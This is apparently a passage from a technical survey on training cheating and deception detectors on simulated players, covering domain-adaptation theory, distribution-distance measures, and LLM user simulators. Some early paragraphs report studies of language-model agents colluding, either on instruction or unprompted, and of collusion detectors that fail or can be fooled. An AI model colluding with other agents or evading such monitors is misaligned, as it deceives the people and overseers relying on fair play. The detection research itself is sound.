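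One published detector could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46, where 0.5 is chance). A reconstruction of another detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a detector with refusers among its honest examples, and it reached an AUROC of 1.00. When they removed the instruction from the text the agents saw, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.61. They also found that testing after the vote allows a shortcut. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it.

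Nobody can read a human player's internal activity this way, so the finding doesn't directly give an error rate for people. But an instruction to cheat also affects what a model writes, so a classifier that reads messages may partly learn how a model writes when instructed. People who decide to cheat on their own have no such instruction. Mohsin and Rahman found that the decision to collude produces some signal of its own, so a detector that can't rely on the effects of an instruction is weaker but not useless.

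### What the label means

A simulated player's label usually records what a researcher programmed or told it to do, but for people we often want to know what they intended, or whether a particular statement was a lie. A classifier can predict the simulated labels perfectly and still fail to identify people's intentions or lies.

In poker, a player can act like a colluder without intending to collude. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, knew of no suitable human data with known colluders, so they simulated 14 players. Two pairs colluded deliberately, one strongly and one weakly. Four other players always acted as if they were colluding with the player on their left or right, to imitate poor players who help others by accident. The researchers scored all 91 possible pairs by how much the two players' actions had increased each other's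 expected winnings.

In the main tests, the four most suspicious pairs consisted entirely of deliberate or accidental colluders. But one of the two scoring methods gave a pair of accidental colluders 120 points and the strong deliberate colluders 109, a difference within the margin of error of about 15. The weak deliberate colluders got only 45. So the method found pairs who helped each other, but its scores didn't show which pairs did so deliberately. Mazrooei and colleagues suggest leaving that judgment to a human expert. The expert's workload would depend on how many human players help others by accident, which can't be learned from a simulation.

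Defining collusion without reference to intent avoids the problem. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) defines it by the payoffs that players receive. That definition applies equally to programs and people, but it could label players as colluders even if they didn't mean to collude, and a company deciding whom to ban would probably want to know about intent.

Agents told to collude may also collude differently from agents that do so unprompted. Rose and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained detectors on agents instructed to collude and tested them in environments where collusion emerged without instruction, and the detectors transferred only partly. All the agents were language models, so the label's meaning can be a problem even when no people are involved, although the environments also differed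 in other ways.

In games about lying, researchers often count everything a player with an evil role says as deceptive, instead of using real labels. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) used this method to train three classifiers on games of Mafia, in which hidden mafiosi try to avoid discovery. It tested them on 2,384 messages from human games of Avalon, where each message had its own label and 18% were deceptive. Most versions of the classifiers labeled every message truthful. This made them 82% accurate, but their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on deceptive and on truthful messages, was about 50%, the same as guessing. After retraining with a different input layout, one classifier labeled every message deceptive.

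Factors other than the label could also explain the failure. Mafia and Avalon are different games, and Clay and colleagues admit that they had trouble labelling the messages themselves. A language model that hadn't trained on the Mafia labels had a balanced accuracy of only 52–53%, so the task is hard even without those labels. But labelling by role is clearly wrong for Avalon, because good players lie too. One of them, Merlin, has to hide his identity or risk losing the game for the good side. Saad and colleagues removed Merlin and the other special roles from their generated games, which also removed one of the main reasons for a good player to deceive.

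### People react to opponents and detectors

When people play against simulated opponents, at least half of the behaviour is human, but people may play differently when they know that they're facing a program, as in the guessing game from Teo's review. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, measured this change in 72 students, who chose numbers from 0 to 100 and aimed for two thirds of the average in their group of three. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude (p = 0.004). Half of them chose a lower number against the models, by 18 points on average.

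The students couldn't have been reacting to how the models played, because they learned only at the end that both models had chosen 50. Students who chose zero, the equilibrium choice, against the models explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Practice could account for part of the drop, since everyone played against the models last, although nobody received feedback in between. The study used early models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and people may expect something different from an AI opponent now.

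People might spare other people more often than they spare bots. If they do, a collusion detector trained on matches between people and bots would underestimate how often honest players spare each other, and would flag too many of them as colluding.

People also react to the detector. Park and colleagues point out that if a game flags everyone above some threshold, cheaters will stay just below it, so data on past cheaters soon become less useful. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on predictions that change what they predict. For example, the route predicted to be fastest may no longer be the fastest once too many drivers follow it.

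Strategic classification is the version of this problem in which people change their features to get a better result from a classifier. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes the standard model, in which a person with features x switches to the features x′ that maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f is how favourably the classifier treats them and c is the cost of the change. A feature is manipulable if people can change it without changing the label. Sparing opponents is manipulable as long as colluders have other ways to help each other, such as sharing information. If colluders learned the detector's rule and spared opponents only 30% of the time, as honest people do, the detector would be no better than picking players at random.

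How strongly people react to a classifier affects how much data it needs. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) analyses classifiers that output a set of possible labels and guarantee that the set will contain the right one in a chosen share of cases. It uses L to measure how strongly people's behaviour shifts when the classifier changes. At L = 0.7, the same guarantee requires about 11 times as much data as if people didn't react. Once L reaches 1, no useful guarantee is possible.

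Players would react the same way to a detector trained on human matches, so if a detector gets worse after its release, the simulated training data aren't necessarily the cause.

### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier h can do on target data:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

- ε_T(h) is the target error, the share of human matches that h gets wrong.
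- ε_S(h) is the source error, the share of simulated matches that h gets wrong.
- H is the set of classifiers that the training procedure can choose from. The collusion detector has four options: flag those who spare an opponent, flag those who don't, flag everyone or flag nobody.
- d_HΔH, the HΔH-divergence, measures how differently the inputs look to these classifiers. One takes two classifiers from H and compares how often they disagree on simulated matches with how often they disagree on human ones. Half the divergence is the largest difference that any pair produces.
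- λ is the lowest combined error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in H can achieve.

When researchers estimate the divergence from a limited number of matches, the bound includes an extra term to account for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of matches grows.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. If h gets a human match wrong, then either h* gets it wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on human matches. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on simulated matches by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on a simulated match only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on simulated matches is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

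In the example, "flag those who spare an opponent" and "flag nobody" disagree on exactly the players who spare an opponent, so half the divergence is the difference between the overall sparing rates in the simulation and among people. That difference is 11.9 points, because the rate is 42.5% in the simulation and 30.6% among people when 2% of them collude and both kinds of players behave differently. The original rule has the lowest combined error, 12.5% on simulated players plus 30.2% on people, so λ is 42.7%.

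| Human players | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, 2% collude | 12.5% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 66.3% | 5.3% |
| Human behaviour, half collude | 12.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 62.5% | 35.0% |
| Human behaviour, 2% collude | 12.5% | 11.9% | 42.7% | 67.1% | 30.2% |

The bound is nearly the same in all three cases, but the actual error ranges from 5% to 35%, so a large bound doesn't prove that a classifier will fail. The divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, which may have nothing to do with the mistakes the classifier being tested makes. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ often makes the bound very loose, because λ includes errors on both kinds of data, and that λ is usually impractical to compute for the sets of classifiers people use.

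A large λ is a much worse sign than a large divergence. Since no classifier has a combined error below λ, the target error must be at least λ minus the source error. When λ is large, a classifier that does well on simulated matches must therefore do badly on human ones. Kouw and Loog also conclude that if the joint error is too large, a classifier trained on source data can never be approximately right about the target.

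λ is also the term that researchers can't estimate without human labels. They can estimate the divergence from unlabelled human matches, because they can check whether two classifiers disagree without knowing which is right. But λ includes an error rate on people, which requires labels to measure. Suppose a company observes that people spare opponents 30.6% of the time. If 2% of them collude and honest people often spare opponents too, the detector's precision could be 4%. If people instead behaved exactly like the simulated players and 34% of them colluded, the overall rate would be the same, but the precision would be 89%. The company couldn't distinguish these cases with any amount of unlabelled data on this feature.

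Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can solve this problem in general. Without labelled target data, neither similar inputs alone nor a small λ alone guarantees success, even if every input implies the same label in both kinds of data.

Their example of similar inputs works roughly as follows. Suppose each match has a score, and a classifier can only choose a cut-off and call everything below it collusion. All the simulated matches have odd scores and are honest, while all the human matches have even scores and involve collusion. The scores cover the same range, so the divergence is tiny. No score has different labels in the two kinds of data, because none occurs in both. But the best rule for the simulated matches is to call everything honest, and that rule gets practically every human match wrong. Here λ is close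 to 1, though nobody could know this without labels from human matches.

### When transfer should work anyway

Transfer should succeed when the features that determine the label behave alike in simulated and human matches, even if everything else differs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A filter trained on one person's mail can work for someone who receives very different emails, if the two people mostly agree about what spam is.

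In the collusion example, suppose the detector used a different feature, one shown by 80% of colluders and 5% of honest players both in the simulation and among people. The detector would still catch 80% of the colluders and accuse 5% of the honest players, even if people chatted more, played worse and spared opponents far more often than the simulated players did. Its precision would fall if collusion were rarer among people, but the company could predict by how much.

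Differences that the classifier can't use don't add to the HΔH-divergence either. Simulated users may be polite in nearly every conversation and people in hardly any, but this doesn't affect a classifier that reads only the moves. But leaving out features may raise λ, because the remaining ones may predict the label less well. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes this as a trade-off between the source error, the divergence and the capacity to adapt, which λ measures.

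The best candidates are features that follow from the definition of the behaviour. Mazrooei and colleagues define collusion as cooperation that benefits the colluders at the others' expense, and their score measures that benefit rather than particular moves. A colluder can easily stop sparing a partner, but must still help the partner in some way to collude. The score also identified the weak colluders, who lost money overall and would have been missed by a search for suspiciously successful players. It worked with two ways of estimating expected winnings, one based on a strategy quite unlike any of the players'.

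That is a reason to expect the score to carry over to people better than a list of suspicious moves would, but Mazrooei and colleagues tested the score only on simulated players. They also needed many hands. The colluding pairs still stood out with 100,000 hands for each combination of three players, a tenth of the original number. Professional online players often play over 400,000 hands a year, but not against the same two opponents.

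## How is the distance between simulated and human behaviour measured?

Researchers can measure how far simulated players are from people by training a classifier to tell them apart, by measuring how similar their matches are, or by sorting matches into types of behaviour and counting each type. All three methods work on human matches that aren't labelled to show who cheated or lied. Without those labels, though, researchers can't tell how many mistakes a detector will make on people.

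### A classifier that tells people from programs

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) compares two data sets by training a classifier to tell them apart. For games, one would mix equal numbers of simulated and human matches, label each match with its source, train a classifier on part of the mixture and test it on the rest. This source classifier is separate from the detector that researchers ultimately want to use. If simulated and human matches have the same distribution, the source classifier's accuracy will be close to 50%. With n test matches, the standard deviation of that accuracy is 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 matches and 1.6 for 1,000.

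The proxy distance converts the source classifier's error rate ε into a distance:

d = 2(1 − 2ε).

The proxy A-distance is 0 for a classifier that guesses (error ε = 0.5) and 2 for one that never makes a mistake. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) explain in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that it approximates the H-divergence, which is closely related to the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The exact H-divergence depends on the best classifier of a given kind for telling simulated data from human data. That classifier is usually too hard to find, so researchers train one and use its error instead.

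In the earlier collusion example, 42.5% of simulated players and 30.6% of people spare an opponent. A source classifier that uses only this feature should label everyone who spares an opponent "simulated" and everyone else "human". It would misclassify 57.5% of the simulated players and 30.6% of the people, an average error of 44%, so d is 0.24, twice the difference between the two sparing rates.

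Such a small difference is easy to miss. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate probability that the test detects it,

Φ((δ√n − z/2) / √(¼ − δ²)),

where δ is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50%, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.64 for the usual 5% significance level. Here δ is about 0.06, so a test on 100 matches would detect the difference about a third of the time, and a test on 1,000 matches 98% of the time. A source classifier that does no better than chance is therefore weak evidence that simulated players behave like people, unless the test set is large.

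Researchers can also use the source classifier to help explain the difference, by looking at the matches it classifies most confidently and the features it relies on. They should do this even when they only want the distance, because a source classifier can use shortcuts too. For example, if the simulator writes its log files in a slightly different format, d may be close to 2 even though the players behave alike.

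### Telling people from bots in Tactical Troops

*Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift* is a video game in which two players take turns moving up to four soldiers each around a map. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, trained a neural network to tell human players from the game's bots. The bots choose a general order for each soldier, such as defending a position, then try out about 30,000 possible continuations per turn to decide how to carry it out.

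The network received up to 250 successive states of each match. Each state consisted of six maps, showing things like obstacles and the health of both sides' soldiers, and 20 numbers, such as the damage each side had done and the grenades it had used. Some of the numbers recorded damage to a player's own side, which is a promising clue for telling bots from people. In one match, a bot with two soldiers left won by firing through one of them to kill the last enemy, which people rarely do.

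| What the network received | Precision on people | Recall on people | F1 on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps and numbers | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Numbers only | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Maps only | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The last column follows from the other two. Świechowski and Ślęzak report an F1 of 0.92 for the full network, which is an average of its F1 on people and its nearly perfect F1 on bots. The 0.59 they report for the maps-only version matches its F1 on people alone, so the two figures aren't comparable. An earlier model that used 20 summary numbers per match had an F1 of 0.58, but it trained on only 800 matches, while the newer study had 93,195, so better features may not account for all of the improvement.

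Only about 4% of those matches included a human player. A program that labelled every match a bot match would therefore have an error rate of 4%, giving a proxy distance of 1.85 even though the program had learned nothing. To avoid this, the formula requires equal numbers of human and bot examples, or an average of the error rates on the two groups. The full network missed 19% of the human cases, and its precision implies that it mislabelled fewer than 1% of the bots. Its average error was therefore about 10%, which gives a proxy distance of about 1.6.

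### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures distance without training a classifier. It starts from a kernel, a function k that says how similar two matches are. If simulated matches resemble each other, and human matches resemble each other, more than simulated matches resemble human ones, the two groups differ. In a formula,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

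where x and x′ are random simulated matches, y and y′ are random human ones, and E denotes an average. The name comes from an equivalent definition, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) states as the largest difference between the average values of a function on the two groups. The kernel determines which functions count, and it limits their size so that nobody can inflate the difference by multiplying a function by a thousand.

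A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical matches and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. According to *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026), researchers often set σ to the median distance between all pairs of data points.

Suppose every simulated player sends five messages per match, while half the people send one and half send nine. Both groups average five messages, so comparing averages shows no difference. The median distance between two players is 4, so σ is 4. The similarity is 1 between two simulated players, 0.57 on average between two people, and 0.61 between a simulated player and a person. MMD² is then 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61, or 0.35. It would be zero if the two groups had the same distribution.

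Lopez-Paz and Oquab object that MMD requires choosing the data representation in advance and that its units mean little. An MMD² of 0.35 is hard to interpret, whereas a classifier's 95% accuracy at identifying the source of matches is easy to understand. They also compared the methods on telling apart research papers from different subfields. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial, the full MMD test in 88–100% of trials, depending on the pair of subfields, and a faster approximation of MMD in 24–97%. MMD has the advantage of using all the data for the comparison, whereas a source classifier needs some of it for training.

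### Missing and invented behaviour

A single distance doesn't show whether simulated players fail to do things that people do or do things that people don't. To find out, researchers can sort all matches into clusters of similar behaviour and compare two sets of proportions. If P(c) is the share of human matches in cluster c and Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, the usual measures are

- forward KL divergence, Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c)), which is large when simulated players rarely show a behaviour that is common among people;
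- backward KL divergence, Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/P(c)), which is large when simulated players often show a behaviour that is rare among people; and
- Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from P and from Q to their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2, which responds to both problems.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler. With natural logarithms, Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0, when two groups have the same proportion of members in each cluster, to about 0.69, when they have no clusters in common.

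In an invented example, 20% of people get angry in the chat and 1% flatter their opponents. One simulator hardly ever produces anger, and another produces far too much flattery.

| | Ordinary | Angry | Flattering | Forward KL | Backward KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 20% | 1% | | | |
| Simulator without anger | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.058 |
| Simulator with flattery | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.059 |
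| Half of each | 79% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.030 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is nearly the same for both simulators, but the KL divergences show that the simulators have opposite faults. Drawing half the matches from each cuts the Jensen-Shannon divergence roughly in half, because their faults partly cancel.

### Twenty-four simulated users

The most thorough measurement of this kind concerns people who use AI assistants, so it is only indirect evidence about games. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection. A language model inferred the user's goal in each conversation. Each of 24 simulated users then pursued the same goals in conversation with an assistant.

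Next, Mehri and colleagues had a language model describe how the user behaved in each conversation, real or simulated, and instructed it to leave out the topic. The descriptions covered requests, responses, background information, communication style, and the function of each message under two standard classification schemes. Software converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorted them into 500 clusters, and the researchers compared the proportions of real and simulated users in each. To check the clusters, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The participants were right 87% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

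For comparison, Mehri and colleagues also measured the divergence between two groups of real users with similar goals. The table shows these results alongside those for six of the simulated users. The last two columns show a source classifier's accuracy on the descriptions and the divergence when the researchers clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions.

| | Jensen-Shannon, coding | Jensen-Shannon, writing | Source classifier's accuracy, coding | Jensen-Shannon on raw text, coding |
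|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | .028 | .020 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .246 | .466 | 96.4% | .059 |
| HumanLM-opinion | .247 | .531 | 96.6% | .046 |
| GPT-5.4 | .248 | .479 | 94.7% | .054 |
| UserLM-8b | .349 | .411 | 90.9% | .170 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .427 | .613 | 98.3% | .042 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | .608 | .660 | 99.3% | .149 |

Even the closest simulated user was much further from real users than real users were from each other. Larger models were not reliably closer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model came closer to people than a 70-billion-parameter one, and so did HumanLM-opinion and UserLM-8b, two small models that other researchers had trained to imitate users. However, UserLM-8b had an unfair advantage because its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

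The simulated users resembled people most in what they requested and what background they gave, and much less in communication style. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for alternatives, rejected proposed solutions and pointed out errors, as people do. But it rarely produced the terse commands common among real users, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they seldom express. This agrees with the comparison of polite simulated users and curt real ones described earlier, but the new method can find such differences without researchers choosing them in advance.

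Mehri and colleagues also tested mixtures, randomly choosing one of two models to play the user in each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave a divergence of .226 on coding and .459 on writing, lower than either model alone. Compared with GPT-5.4 alone, mixing it with UserLM-8b, which behaves unlike the other models, lowered divergence on writing to .401 but raised it slightly on coding. Mixing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 mini raised divergence on both.

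For fixed clusters, an even mixture of two simulators can't have a higher Jensen-Shannon divergence from real users than the average of the two simulators' divergences. A mixture is therefore only interesting if it diverges less than the better simulator alone, as the mixture of Gemini and GPT-5.4 did. But the gain was small. On coding, the mixture closed less than a tenth of the gap between the best single simulator's divergence and the divergence among real users.

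### The User-Sim Index

In most games a player's behaviour affects what the opponent does and who wins, so researchers may want to compare outcomes too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared outcomes in customer service. They asked 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, and had 31 simulators play the same customers. In the main study, the people and simulators all talked to the same AI agent, GPT-5.2. The evidence is again indirect, but customer service resembles a game in that both sides take turns and the customer has a goal.

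The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four compare behaviour:

- communication style, such as politeness and message length;
- information pattern, meaning how much the customer reveals and how early;
- clarification, such as questions and expressions of uncertainty; and
- reaction to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

Each of these is an average over several features. For a feature with value M among simulated customers and H among people, the score is 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H), which is 100 when the values are equal. For example, 29% of human messages had three words or fewer, but only 1% of GPT-4o's did, so GPT-4o scores 7 on that feature.

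The remaining scores concern outcomes. One compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers in five groups of tasks, from easy to hard. Zhou and colleagues call the average difference expected calibration error, though here the term refers to a gap between two success rates. To get the score, they subtract this error from 1 and multiply the result by 100. The sixth score measures how closely a simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

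| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Difference in agent's success | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

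DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who were usually more cooperative and gave more information at the start.

The index has some weaknesses. It identifies most behaviours by matching words, and it counts a complaint as a reaction to an error even if the agent made none. Most of its behavioural features are averages, so identical simulated customers with the right average politeness would get a perfect score for politeness, even though real customers range from rude to effusive. Averaging the six component scores can also hide large differences between them, so Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting them separately.

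Bringing one feature of simulated behaviour closer to human behaviour can move others further away. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like a real customer, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Comparing people with people

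Two groups of people never behave identically, so the distance between simulated players and people has to be compared with the distance between two groups of people. Some of that distance is due to chance: if two samples of n conversations each are drawn from the same population and sorted into k clusters, their Jensen-Shannon divergence averages about (k − 1)/(4n). For Mehri and colleagues' 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations, that is .025. They found a divergence of .028 between two groups of real users on coding, so the groups were practically indistinguishable by this measure. The best simulator's divergence from real users was .246, which is too large to be chance.

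The baseline matters even more when it is high. When Mehri and colleagues looked at only one scheme for classifying what messages do, the divergence on coding was .321 between two groups of real users and .505 to .676 for the simulators. Without the baseline, a reader would attribute all of the simulators' divergence to simulation. The simulators' forward KL was also larger than their backward KL, which Mehri and colleagues take as a sign that simulators miss some of the variety in what people do. But forward KL was also larger between two groups of real users (.630 against .414), so at least part of the imbalance is not due to simulation.

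A good baseline differs from the main comparison only in who is playing. Mehri and colleagues' baseline also differs in the assistant, because the real users had all talked to ChatGPT while the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5. People adapt to the assistant they are using, so some of the measured distance may come from the assistant. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by using the same agent throughout, and they repeated the human experiment with three separate groups. The groups scored only 87.4 against each other on communication style, so a simulator shouldn't have to reach 100.

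For a game, researchers could divide the human players into two groups and train a source classifier to tell the groups apart. All of one person's matches should go into the same group, because otherwise the groups will look more alike than two groups of different people would. Comparing beginners with experts would also be useful. If the simulated players are no further from the average person than experts are, being simulated may not be the main problem.

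### The features decide the answer

The distance between simulated players and people also depends on which features one compares. The Tactical Troops network recognised people much better from a few running totals than from maps. Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest that people and bots are hard to tell apart in rock-paper-scissors, where every move is reasonable. That is true of a single round, but over 300 rounds language models detected patterns that people missed, so a source classifier with the whole record might tell them apart.

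Mehri and colleagues' results change even more. On raw text, all 24 simulators looked close to people on coding, with divergences between .039 and .170, and Claude Haiku 4.5 looked closer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. On descriptions of behaviour, divergences were between .246 and .608, and Gemini was far closer than Haiku. Mehri and colleagues attribute the low raw-text values to overlap in wording and meaning, which is plausible because the simulated users had the same goals as the real ones. If a real user and a simulated user both ask for help with a sorting program, clustering by raw text will probably put them together, even if they ask in very different ways.

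The method of comparison matters even when the features stay the same. On the behavioural descriptions for coding, UserLM-8b was the hardest simulator for the source classifier to recognise, but only seventh best by Jensen-Shannon divergence. A source classifier can use small but consistent differences, while clustering mostly detects differences large enough to move a conversation into another group. The two measures still agree fairly well overall. But the classifier's accuracies range from 90.9% to 99.6%, which puts all the proxy distances between 1.64 and 1.99, so they give little indication of how much worse the worst simulators are.

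The distance also depends on the task. HumanLM-opinion was almost the closest simulator to real users on coding, yet it scored only 46.9 on the User-Sim Index. Zhou and colleagues think it and similar models had trouble following the complicated instructions for playing a customer. Researchers who need simulated players for a game should therefore measure the distance in that game, using the same features as their detector.

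### Why distance doesn't give the loss of accuracy

A distance measures how much human behaviour differs from simulated behaviour, but not whether the difference makes classification harder. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) makes this point about detecting when a model's predictions have got worse, and cites experiments on income and hospital readmission data in which a shift was harmless. Human cheaters might be clumsier than simulated ones and easier to catch, in which case a larger distance would mean fewer errors.

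Many differences don't affect the classifier at all. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes an "effective divergence" that takes this into account:

D_eff = Σ φⱼDⱼ,

where Dⱼ is the distance on feature j and φⱼ is the share of the classifier's decisions that depends on that feature, so features that the classifier ignores add nothing.

On the customer-service tasks, GPT-4o's communication style was very unlike people's, scoring 31.5 against 87.4 among people. But the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its success rate with people by 0.096 on average, only slightly more than the 0.081 difference between groups of people. A large difference in style therefore needn't change the outcome much, although the agent here isn't a classifier.

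Weighting the features still doesn't solve conditional shift. The collusion detector uses only one feature and was tested on three human groups, yet it made the most errors with the group closest to the simulated players on that feature and the fewest with the most distant group.

Experiments on other problems have given mixed results. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated text on the output of different language models, and measured in three ways how far each model's writing was from the ChatGPT text in the training data. By all three measures, the detectors tended to lose less AUROC on the more distant models. One possible reason is that a text can differ from ChatGPT's by being even less like human writing.

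By contrast, *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a traffic-control program, trained by reinforcement learning, that performed worse as the distance grew. The distance was the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of how traffic was divided among the signal phases, which such a program has to manage. This suggests that a distance is more informative when it measures something that directly affects the task. For games, how players respond to earlier moves may be a better thing to measure than how often they make each move.

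Theory doesn't provide a conversion either. Ben-David and colleagues' bound gives only an upper limit. *ODD* (2025), a paper on estimating a model's performance on new data, notes that such bounds seldom yield a direct estimate of performance because the divergence is generally so hard to estimate.

Researchers could learn more by measuring the distance separately for each class. In the collusion example, this would show that human colluders spare opponents less often than simulated colluders do, and that honest humans spare opponents more often than simulated honest players do, even when the overall rates are almost the same. However, this requires labelled human matches.

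## How well do models trained on language-model players predict human choices?

In one persuasion game, a model trained only on language-model players predicted people's choices slightly better than the same model trained on 110 people. This took several hundred generated players, and only one of the five language models researchers tried was good enough. Predicting choices is an easier test of transfer than detecting cheating or lying, because the label is what the player did, which means the same thing for a program and a person.

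### The hotel game

In the game that Shapira and colleagues use, a person plays a traveller and a bot plays a travel agent. The agent has seven Booking.com reviews of a hotel, each with a score out of ten. The hotel counts as good if the scores average at least 8, as they do for about half of the 1,068 hotels in the game. The agent sends the traveller the text of one review without its score, and the traveller decides whether to go. The traveller earns a point for going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. The agent gains whenever the traveller goes, even to a bad hotel.

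A game lasts ten rounds with the same agent, who offers a new hotel each round. The traveller learns after each round whether the hotel was good, so trust matters. A traveller who believed a glowing review of a terrible hotel in round two has good reason to doubt a glowing review in round three.

Each person met six agents in turn, including the greedy and honest ones described earlier. The "average" agent sends the review closest to the mean score. The "ambiguous" agent sends the best review of a good hotel and a middling review of a bad one, which lets it bluff without an obvious lie. The last two adapt to the traveller. One looks only at whether the traveller went last time, while the other considers the hotel's quality and how many points the traveller has.

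### Replacing the travellers with language models

The human data consist of 71,579 decisions by 210 people. Shapira and colleagues used only each person's first two games against each agent, because people answered faster in later games and had probably stopped paying attention. Two games of ten rounds against each of six agents make 120 decisions per person, or at most 25,200 in total.

Five language models then played the traveller: Qwen-2-72B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Chat-Bison and two sizes of Llama 3. They received much the same instructions as people and met the same agents and hotels. Each model supplied between 1,056 and 4,177 players. Simulating one Qwen player took seven and a half minutes on eight graphics processors, so the full set of Qwen players took about three weeks.

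To make the players less alike, the researchers began each one's prompt with a sentence giving it a persona. The eight personas were an optimist, a pessimist, and six travellers who cared especially about price, facilities, the room, location, staff or cleanliness. The researchers compared mixed personas with identical prompts only for Chat-Bison. The predictor needed fewer players to reach a given accuracy when it was trained on mixed personas, and the difference grew as the target accuracy rose. The personas may not be realistic, since a traveller's points depend only on the hotel's average score, but they could still help by exposing the predictor to more varied behaviour.

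The predictor was an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before. Its input was a list of features rather than the review text, such as whether the positive part of the review mentions the staff, whether the traveller went last time, and whether the last hotel was good. For each of 50 random splits, the researchers tested the predictor on 100 people, leaving 110 to train the human-trained reference. All the splits draw on the same 210 people, so they don't show how much the results would change with new participants.

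### Accuracy

The table shows the percentage of human choices that the LSTM predicted correctly after training on different numbers of generated players. The reference model, trained on data from 110 people, reached about 77.6%. People went to the hotel about 1.4 times as often as they stayed at home, so always predicting "go" would be right about 58% of the time.

| Source of the training data | 64 players | 256 players | 1,024 players | 4,096 players |
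|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-72B | 77.12 | 77.72 | 78.63 | 79.08 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.13 | 76.67 | 77.34 | |
| Chat-Bison | 73.65 | 74.72 | 75.75 | 76.04 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.84 | 75.53 | 75.74 | |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.04 | 71.72 | 71.54 | 71.93 |
| Sentiment only | 76.40 | 76.38 | 76.67 | 76.59 |

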